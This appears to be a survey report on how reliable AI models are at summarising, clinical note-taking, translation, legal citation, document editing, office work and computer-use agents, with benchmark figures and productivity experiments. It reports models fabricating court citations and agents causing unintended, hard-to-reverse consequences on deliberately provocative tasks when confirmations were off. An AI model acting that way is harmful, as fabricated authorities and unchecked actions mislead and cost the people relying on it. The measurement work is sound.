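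Human raters agreed that people's summaries were more faithful and informative, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. On research papers, the human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third. This is a problem for the manager with the 20-page report, because she most wants summaries of long documents. She might not match these writers, though. Liu and colleagues also commissioned 120 new summaries to rule out that the models had seen the originals in training, and gave the writers up to two hours for each.

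Language models tend to overstate findings when they summarise scientific research. For example, a trial finds that a drug relieved pain in 60 adults, and the summary says that the drug relieves pain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that most of the models generalised too broadly, even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison with human summaries, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models. Those models are now out of date. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a small study that included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that unsupported claims were the main fault in summaries of clinical trials, but only one annotator scored the 51 pairs of outputs.

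### Clinical notes

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. They also work from supplied material, in this case the conversation, but they must first recognize the speech correctly.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from summer 2024, which are already out of date. Thirty-one physicians at one Californian health system assessed 356 AI drafts of notes from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real information in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

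In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three newer commercial scribes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through them, mostly in August 2026, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 then searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these important enough to review. Two models checked those, with instructions to reject any finding they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes.

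The maximum paracetamol dose in one note was half what the clinician had said. Another note listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. Two of the three products described physical examinations even though the consultations were by telephone. Some errors might be rarer in a clinic, where the scribe can often consult the patient's record. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

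Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the reviewer's instructions. They repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with the same model and evidence, but told the model to be lenient towards the proposed errors. The share of proposed errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians checked samples of the upheld findings and agreed with 20 out of 21 and 12 out of 12. They also judged every rejected finding in their samples to be a genuine error, so 31.3% is probably too low, unless clinicians tend to agree with any proposed error they are shown.

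In the largest sentence-by-sentence study of clinical notes, which Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This is a rate per sentence, so although it is much lower than Taylor's 11.5%, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one of these is about 12%.

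#### Clinicians make mistakes too

Studies that compared AI scribes with clinicians got opposite results. UW Medicine describes a study by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes scored lower on all ten aspects of quality, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination. On a visit about back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3.

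At Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, an AI scribe's notes were better than the clinicians' handwritten notes in 48 of 49 encounters and tied with them in the other. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* estimates that moderate to severe hallucinations, distortions and omissions were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes as in the scribe's.

The two results are compatible because the clinicians worked under very different conditions. Those in the American study wrote from a recording and had no patients waiting. The South African notes came from ordinary hospital work, and notes written in a hurry between patients are much easier to improve on. For a clinician deciding whether to use a scribe, the relevant comparison is with the notes she writes on a busy day. Fox and colleagues report that one scribe vendor found hallucinations in 31% of its own notes and 20%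 of physicians' notes on the same encounters. Either physicians invent things in a fifth of their notes or the raters applied a very strict standard.

### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician summarises the stay and says what should happen next. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of physician and model summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Clinicians who didn't know which version was which rated the two about equally correct, but found the model's summaries more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected 3.1% of the model's.

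Omissions are hard to score because physicians leave things out too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication and six drafts with omissions. Six physicians had written their own notes on the same six cases, and 58% of those notes left out the same item as the model's draft. Most of the missing items probably didn't matter much.

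Physicians also include information that no model could have found in the record. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split the physicians' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts, and a model found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. For summaries by two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-v2-70B, the figures were 65.4% and 63.5%. Dua and colleagues stress that a fact without support in the notes need not be wrong. For example, a physician knows what she has just decided about a patient's medication, even if nobody has written it down yet. An audit that followed the usual rule of counting unsupported facts as errors would therefore rate the physicians' summaries far worse than the models'.

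The models also missed many facts that were in the notes. Llama's summaries contained about a third of the 6,301 facts that physicians had included and the notes supported. The summaries also included thousands of other facts from the notes, so they had room for the missing ones, but the model selected different facts. Epoch's models had similar trouble picking out the key findings.

### Translation

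A translator doesn't have to choose what to include, because every sentence needs a counterpart. Models compare much better with people at this task. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which annotators mark the errors in each translation by type and severity. They also mark the errors in a human translation, usually the one other researchers treat as the right answer.

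Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed these annotations for 2022 to 2024. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, the two human translations from English into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19 entries. The human translation ranked eighth of 15 from English into Spanish and second of 15 from Japanese into Chinese. Kim and colleagues add that language models could match or exceed human translation in the 2024 and 2025 contests.

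Annotators found at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the segments (short stretches of text) that people had translated, depending on the language pair. These include small errors and matters of style, so they don't mean that human translators usually get the meaning wrong. A translation can be better than a professional's and still contain errors, and the rankings don't show how often the winning system made them. Annotators also disagree about what counts as an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human annotators and between people and models, with large differences between languages and subjects. A gap of one or two places in the ranking may therefore mean very little.

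For an ordinary letter in a common language, a customer has little reason to expect fewer errors from an average professional translator than from a good model. But in a contract, one wrong date or name can matter more than the rest of the page. Kim and colleagues found mistakes in names in human translations too, and showed that automatic scoring methods are poor at detecting when a name in the human reference is wrong. A good automatic score is therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

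### Answers from search and memory

In all the tasks so far, somebody gave the model a source. When someone asks a chatbot about the news, it has to find the source itself, choose between conflicting reports and identify any that are out of date.

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU's press release, 20% of the answers had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because it handled sources badly. According to the full report, results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study. All four assistants have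 changed their models since the 2025 study, so these rates are also out of date.

Xia and colleagues present their browser audit as a correction to this pessimistic picture. They found contradictions in 2.5% of sentences, which at ten sentences per summary means about 22% of summaries contain at least one, compared with the EBU's 20% of answers. The browsers still seem to have done better, because the EBU counted only major problems and many of the browsers' contradictions were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular. But the browsers also used newer models, and a model rather than journalists did most of the checking. Supplying the article probably helps, but we can't tell from these two audits how much.

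When language models write from memory, fewer of their claims can be confirmed as the subject becomes more obscure. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a model wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, moving step by step from well-known subjects to less familiar ones. An audit of 20,092 claims confirmed 94% of those about the best-known subjects and 56% of those about the most obscure. The share of demonstrably false claims stayed below 2% throughout, but the share that the auditors couldn't verify grew.

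*LLMPEDIA* is too generous in concluding that the model didn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that outside evidence simply didn't cover the model's knowledge. The auditors could not check 40% of the claims, so the true error rate for obscure subjects could be anywhere from under 2% to 44%. Kalai's argument about birthdays also gives a reason to expect that models guess most often about rare facts. For someone who needs to rely on the article, a claim that nobody can verify is not much better than a false one.

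### Citations in court filings

A lawyer's brief draws on the client's file, which is supplied, and on earlier cases, which somebody has to find. Models sometimes make up convincing citations to such cases. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief in a Social Security appeal that cited three nonexistent cases, including *Brown v. Colvin*, each with a case number and the initials of a real judge. The court found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

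Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court cases involving such material. It listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries by November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counted the American decisions in the database that involved lawyers rather than people representing themselves. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10.

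We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with a model's help. Courts also notice only some of the bad citations, and may have become better at noticing them. The increase could come from more use or closer checking, even if the models had improved. The numbers also lack a human baseline, although lawyers surely misdescribed cases before chatbots existed.

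UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading research tools that search a legal database before answering. Those tools have since been through several generations of models, so the figures are out of date, but they show that a model with access to real cases can still make false statements about them, such as misreporting what the court decided.

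The same thing happens outside court. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that went out unchecked from their own company. It credited a real lawyer with winning a real appeal, when he had only written about the decision.

Courts have begun to respond with rules about checking. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that a person must verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Part of this work is easy to automate, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss doing so in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* A program can look up a case number in seconds and report that no such case exists. But someone usually has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument.

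## Tests of exact editing, calculation and actions in software

A computer can mark exact work only if someone has first supplied the correct result. For long edits to real documents this is expensive, because an expert has to make every edit by hand. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this expense by telling models to make an edit and then undo it, so that the original document served as the correct result.

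### Edit, undo, compare

The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes and film subtitles to crystal structures and Python programs. In one example, the model splits the accounting ledger of a non-profit, Hack Club, into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same content as the original, so its work can be checked by comparing the two, without anyone having to work out what the separate files should have looked like. Other pairs of instructions convert the amounts to euros and back, or change the ledger's format and restore it.

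The test has 310 such setups. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of instructions, and related documents that the model doesn't need. The model makes ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. It starts each trip from the result of the last one, and nobody checks its work in between.

Comparing the two versions letter by letter would be misleading, because changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg makes no difference to a recipe, while changing it to 800 g ruins it. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A score of 75% means that the weighted parts match the original to that extent, not that a quarter of the words are wrong. General-purpose comparisons, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge, captured at most a quarter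 of the variation in these scores, which suggests that asking a second model whether the two versions match is a poor way to check an edit.

The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column is based on the assumption that every round trip preserves the same share of the document as the first round trip.

| Model | Score after one round trip | After five | After ten | After ten, with simple compounding |
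|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | Under 1% |

The top three models, which were among the best available in early 2026, lost 25% on average, and all 19 together lost about half. All of these models are now out of date. The test's results suggest that newer ones lose less, since GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

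### A few large failures

Simple compounding predicts Gemini's losses well at first. It gives a score of 82% after six round trips, and Gemini scored 83.9%. The losses then slowed, and the last four round trips together lowered the score by only three points. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips for a few models, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7%, whereas compounding predicts about 5%.

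Repetition probably explains part of this. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and a model can't lose the same detail twice. Differences between documents matter too. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% in every round trip, the average would be 96.8% after one round trip, the same as Gemini's, but 76% rather than 72% after ten, because the undamaged documents would keep the average higher.

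The losses were very uneven. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the end. These failures caused 86% of the model's total loss, or roughly 43 points for each run that had one. Smaller errors took less than three points off the average run. So hardly any documents scored near the average of 80.9%, since most came back nearly intact and some were badly damaged.

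A user who tries Gemini on one edit will therefore probably see no serious damage, and may conclude that it is safe to let the model edit the document unsupervised. A short trial can also make different models look alike. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten.

As models improve, their errors also shift from mostly deleting content to mostly keeping it but getting it wrong. A bookkeeper can catch a deletion by counting the entries, but if the model has moved a payment to the wrong category, the count and the total are still right.

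### Python survives better than prose

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it scores at least 98% after all 20 interactions. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python programs, the only kind of document for which most models were ready. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds. Models also did well with descriptions of databases, molecules and chess games, which are repetitive and have a regular structure. They did worse with fiction, recipes, earnings statements and music notation.

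This is a serious problem for the idea that language models are reliable when the material is language. They could take a program apart and put it back together almost without loss, but they couldn't do the same with a short story. However, the story edits in this test were exact tasks, like the program edits, because the models had to preserve everything they weren't asked to change. A model that improved a sentence along the way would lose points, though an author who had asked for a new draft might welcome the change.

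Models may be better at Python because developers can train them on it with automatic checks, as Wei's argument would lead us to expect. Laban and colleagues suggest something similar. Each kind of document has its own scoring program, so another possibility is that the one for Python is more lenient. But it would have to be much more lenient to make 17 models look ready, including several that did badly nearly everywhere else.

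GPT-5.2 did much worse at edits that reorganised the whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than at local changes to the text. It is safer to ask a model to correct a client's name throughout a contract than to rearrange the contract by subject.

### Shorter documents and better tools

Users can prevent some of the damage by pasting in one section of a report instead of uploading the whole project folder. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 interactions with documents of about 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half, but 59.9% with documents ten times as long. Its score also rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when Laban and colleagues left out related documents that weren't needed for the task.

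All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse than they did without them, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Without tools, a model has to write out the whole document again and can introduce mistakes anywhere, including in the parts that should stay the same. A search-and-replace command would change only the part that needs editing, but the models often rewrote entire files even when they had tools. GPT-4.1 edited by running code only 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 45% of the time. The models also had to read two to five times as much text when they worked with tools.

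Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, so a better one might have changed the result. Their employer, Microsoft Research, made this point after the paper had attracted attention, in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). The notes describe the experiment as a stress test of unsupervised work and stress that it doesn't measure whether the model completed the task or whether users were satisfied. They add that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops, in which the software makes a change, checks the result and corrects it if necessary.

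The first point is fair. Few people ask for an edit, undo it and repeat this ten times, and a document that loses 3% in one round trip may still be worth having if the edit saved an hour. Microsoft Research gives no figures for the second point, and there is some evidence against it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) studied a commercial agent designed around verification loops. On GAIA, a test of questions for general assistants, the loops added only about one percentage point, too little to separate clearly from the effects of the system's other parts. GAIA doesn't test editing, and checking may help more with documents, where software can compare the old and new versions line by line.

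### Word files, slides and spreadsheets

DELEGATE-52 uses plain text, but most office documents also contain styles, fields, comments, shapes and charts. A line in large bold type can look like a heading without being one, and then it won't appear in the table of contents. *WordEval* (2026) tests for this with 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. It checks the objects inside the file, such as a style's name or a shape's rotation, rather than the printed page.

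Small faults of this kind can make an almost perfect edit fail. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) reports results for 50 easy office edits. On each of the first four, OpenAI's Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check, while two rival systems passed. Codex passed other edits that one or both of the rivals failed. Whether 90 out of 100 is good enough depends on what is missing and whether the user would notice.

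Some damage to a file comes from the software that opens and saves it, rather than from the model. *EditPPT* (2026) opened and saved 28 slide decks without editing anything. LibreOffice changed 4.5% of the shapes in a typical deck. Google Slides could import only 19 of the decks, and it changed 19.4% of the shapes in a typical one. A person editing slides in Google Slides can do this much damage too, so a fair test of a model has to subtract the damage done by the software.

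Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, tested complete office jobs. Their 100 tasks came from requests by people who do such work, and each took a junior worker 2.3 hours on average. The result was usually a Word document, a set of slides or a spreadsheet. The score for a task is

*U* × max(0, *S*) / *S*⁺,

where *U* is 1 if the file opens and is usable and 0 if it isn't, *S* is the number of points earned minus penalties for damage, and *S*⁺ is the highest possible number of points. Suppose a spreadsheet meets 15 of 20 equally important requirements but loses five points because the model spoiled some of the existing contents. It scores 50%. If it also fails one usability check, it scores nothing.

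| | Score | Tasks that scored zero | Hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human version | 27.8 | 29% | 2.3 | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | – | 0.5 | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 38% | 0.2 | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 50% | 0.2 | $0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 51% | 2.3 | $1.76 |

The human score is surprisingly low, especially since Zhou and colleagues had at least two people do each task and counted only the better version. Either junior workers hand in unusable files for more than a quarter of such jobs, or the marking is stricter than an ordinary manager's would be, and probably both are partly true. The models' scores would look terrible without this comparison, but the best model got almost two thirds of the human score in less than a quarter of the time. That doesn't make it the better choice, because a manager would still have to repair a poor file,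 and the model's is likely to need more repair. Zhou and colleagues tested only Chinese models and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best available models may well be closer to people.

### Accounts, tax and financial models

The newest models still fail most of the difficult accounting tasks that researchers give them. *GDP.xlsx* is one of the easier tests, and its best model passed 38.3% of attempts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments, with 1,789 files in total. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 15.8%.

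Both companies sell data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in tests that models fail. The tests also demand much more than calculation. A model that uses a program or a spreadsheet formula to add up a column is unlikely to get the sum wrong, but it can still put the wrong numbers into the column. The tax agents have to read a client's records and notice problems the client has missed, which takes judgement as well as accuracy.

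The ranking of models depends on the subject. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of its tax attempts, twice GPT-6 Astra's 4.8%, but on the financial-modelling tasks Astra passed 15.8% and Fable 7.9%. An accountant who chose between them using the results of one test would have chosen the model that did worse on the other.

These tests understate how well a model would handle the bookkeeper's 200 entries. Her job is much simpler than a partnership's tax return, and a small program can check most of it. The tests are a better guide for someone who wants a model to turn a shoebox of receipts into a finished tax return.

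### How long a task can be

A percentage score means little unless you know how hard the test is. METR, the research group behind the study of experienced programmers, therefore measures difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That figure is the person's working time, and o3 itself might need five minutes or five hours for the same task.

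To estimate a horizon, METR first times people doing the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

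In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by a factor of 14. The bookkeeper's break-even success rate was 91%. On a curve through METR's two points, Opus 4.6 would reach that rate only on tasks of about 11 minutes, and her ledger takes her 80 minutes. This shows how little a 14-hour horizon may mean to someone who needs the work to be right, although the 11 minutes aren't a prediction for her, because software tasks aren't ledgers.

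These estimates are very uncertain. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to the best models now completing nearly all the tasks, and to the human times for the few long tasks often being guessed instead of measured.

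METR also based its human times on the average of successful attempts, which leaves out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of progress hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the curve's assumption that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. If this is right, the 11-minute figure from the curve above could easily be wrong by a large factor, and cutting a half-hour software task into five-minute pieces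 probably wouldn't help much.

Horizons have continued to grow. Cotra reports that they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Extrapolating at these rates from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 gives roughly 30 to 70 hours by December. But in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

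METR's update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress on tasks that a program can check has continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did much worse on the others. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, at Epoch AI, models analysed data well but designed experiments badly.

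### Operating other people's software

Most of METR's tasks involve programming, where the model writes commands and reads text. Booking a trip or updating a customer record often means using the buttons, menus and forms of software made for people. The model receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click, and gets a new picture.

OSWorld 2.0 tests actions in software with 108 tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The score depends on whether the computer ends up in the right state. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75.

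Astra's score of 72.6% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra completed. An agent that did about three quarters of every task and finished none could get the same score. Partial credit makes sense for comparing models, but a half-completed booking may be worse than none. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work offline, which excludes live airline websites. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%.

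Models find it hard to click in the right place. *PointerBench* (2026) tests how precisely they can point at things on a screen. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall success rate, 83.2%, with rates from 69.6% to 97.6% on the test's three parts. At the overall rate, a task that needed 20 clicks and allowed no misses would succeed about 2.5% of the time. Agents do far better because they can see that a menu hasn't opened and click again. Clicking the wrong date in a calendar is more dangerous because the calendar closes just as it would after a correct click.

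An agent can sometimes write code that changes a file directly instead of working through the screen. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods using the model Kimi K2.6. On their own office tasks, the agent scored 14.4 when it could only write code and 0.8 when it could only click. On the office tasks from OSWorld, which are much shorter, it scored 55.6 with code alone, 68.9 with clicking alone and 77.6 with both. For long work on files, it seems wise to use an agent that can edit them with code, though this isn't an option on a website that offers only buttons.

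The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding test of this kind because it uses whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. At its release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Today's leading models are all newer, so the figure mainly shows that agents could then do well on short tasks and still fail almost all of these projects.

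### Right every time

If the same job comes up every week, consistency matters more than average success. If failures are independent, a weekly job that goes right 97% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting through a year without a failure.

Tau-bench, a 2024 test in which agents help simulated customers of a shop or an airline, made this a standard measurement. It runs each task several times and calculates pass^*k*, the probability that *k* attempts would all succeed. If an agent solves a task *c* times in *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

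[*c*(*c* − 1)…(*c* − *k* + 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1)],

which is the chance of drawing only successes when you pick *k* of the *n* attempts at random. With six successes in eight attempts, the average success rate is 75%, but the chance that four attempts all succeed is only 21%. The test then averages these estimates over all tasks. GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, would have solved fewer than a quarter of the shop's tasks eight times out of eight.

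The more common pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises as *k* grows, while pass^*k* falls. An advertisement that gives pass@*k* can make an erratic model look excellent. The measure is reasonable for a programmer with good tests, who can use them to find the attempt that worked. It doesn't suit a task like refunding a customer, because the shop can't make eight attempts and keep only the best one.

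Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, concluded in early 2026 that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

A model that rarely fails on a single try does much worse when a question counts only if the model also gets close variants right. If it answers 97% of easy questions correctly and its attempts are independent, requiring four correct variants as well lowers its score to 86%.

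Variants matter because real tasks never repeat exactly. Next week's refund request will come from another customer, with a different order number and different wording. An agent that handles one wording but not the other is unreliable, even if it answers each the same way every time.

### Actions that can't be undone

A bad draft does no harm until someone uses it, but an agent's actions take effect immediately, so a person can check them first only if the agent stops to ask.

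Suppose a model writes a reply to the shop's customer that promises a $400 refund instead of $40. The owner can correct the amount if she reads the draft before it's sent. If an agent has already sent it, she has to pay the extra $360 or write again to take back the promise, and the already annoyed customer has to deal with the mistake too.

OpenAI measures how often models cause unintended consequences on computer tasks that it chose because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did so in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22%. These rates don't apply to ordinary bookings because the tasks are deliberately difficult, and the comparison with Anthropic's models may be less reliable because OpenAI wrote the test. The improvement from Sol to Astra is still large. OpenAI turned off the confirmations and reviews that its products normally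 use. Adding its automatic reviewer lowered Sol's rate from 22% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%.

An agent that asks for confirmation before paying can make many more mistakes and still save time. Suppose a traveller takes 40 minutes to book a trip by hand, and five minutes to tell an agent what to book and check the result. The agent saves her 35 minutes when it gets the trip right. If a wrong date costs her a non-refundable fare that takes ten hours to earn, the agent breaks even at an error rate of 35/600, or about 6%. If the agent stops before paying and she notices the wrong date, she loses only the 40 minutes it takes to book the trip herself, so the agent breaks even at an error rate of 35/40, or seven in eight.

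This works only if she reads the confirmation page properly, which is easy for one trip but tedious when an agent asks permission 50 times a day. It makes more sense to require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying, sending, deleting and publishing, and to let the agent search and fill in forms without it. Keeping the original of a document gives similar protection. A model can still corrupt a ledger, but the bookkeeper can compare the two versions and restore the old one if she notices the error in time.

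## Experiments that timed people with and without a model

Computer-marked tests leave out the time a person spends approving an agent's payments or comparing two versions of a ledger. Experiments that randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without a model include that time, along with the time spent writing requests, waiting for the model and fixing its output.

### The first experiments

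In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each in early 2023. Marketers, managers and others wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first task without ChatGPT. For the second, half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and the writers earned more for better grades.

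Writers without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those with access took 11 minutes (40%) less and earned 18% higher grades. Among those with access, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. People who had done well kept their high grades and saved about as much time.

The ChatGPT group did hardly any checking. A third of them submitted ChatGPT's first reply unedited. Those who edited it spent 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, mostly on small changes that didn't improve their grades. This was sensible because the tasks didn't require precise facts. Noy and Zhang left fact-checking out partly because they couldn't afford to pay graders to do it. An extra 11 minutes of checking per text would have cancelled out the time saved.

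In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, which is equivalent to 13% less time per problem. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting. The gain was about 30% for less skilled workers, while the best workers got only slightly faster. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

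The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, even though models tend to do better on common tasks, as in McCoy's experiments. The support workers already knew how to solve the common problems, and a model saves more work when it adds more to what the person knows. The workers also did better than before when the assistant was temporarily out of service, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. An experiment that timed one task per person would have missed that benefit.

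In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants did 18 realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Consultants who had started below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

The experiment also included a task designed so that the model would give a convincing wrong answer. According to One Useful Thing, the newsletter of co-author Ethan Mollick, the researchers had trouble finding a task that consultants would consistently do better than the model, so they built one around its blind spots. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the problem right. With it, only 60% to 70% did, so about twice as many got it wrong. Because the researchers chose the task for this purpose, the result shows how much harm a misleading answer can do to good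 professionals, but not how often models give one.

### Email, meetings and documents

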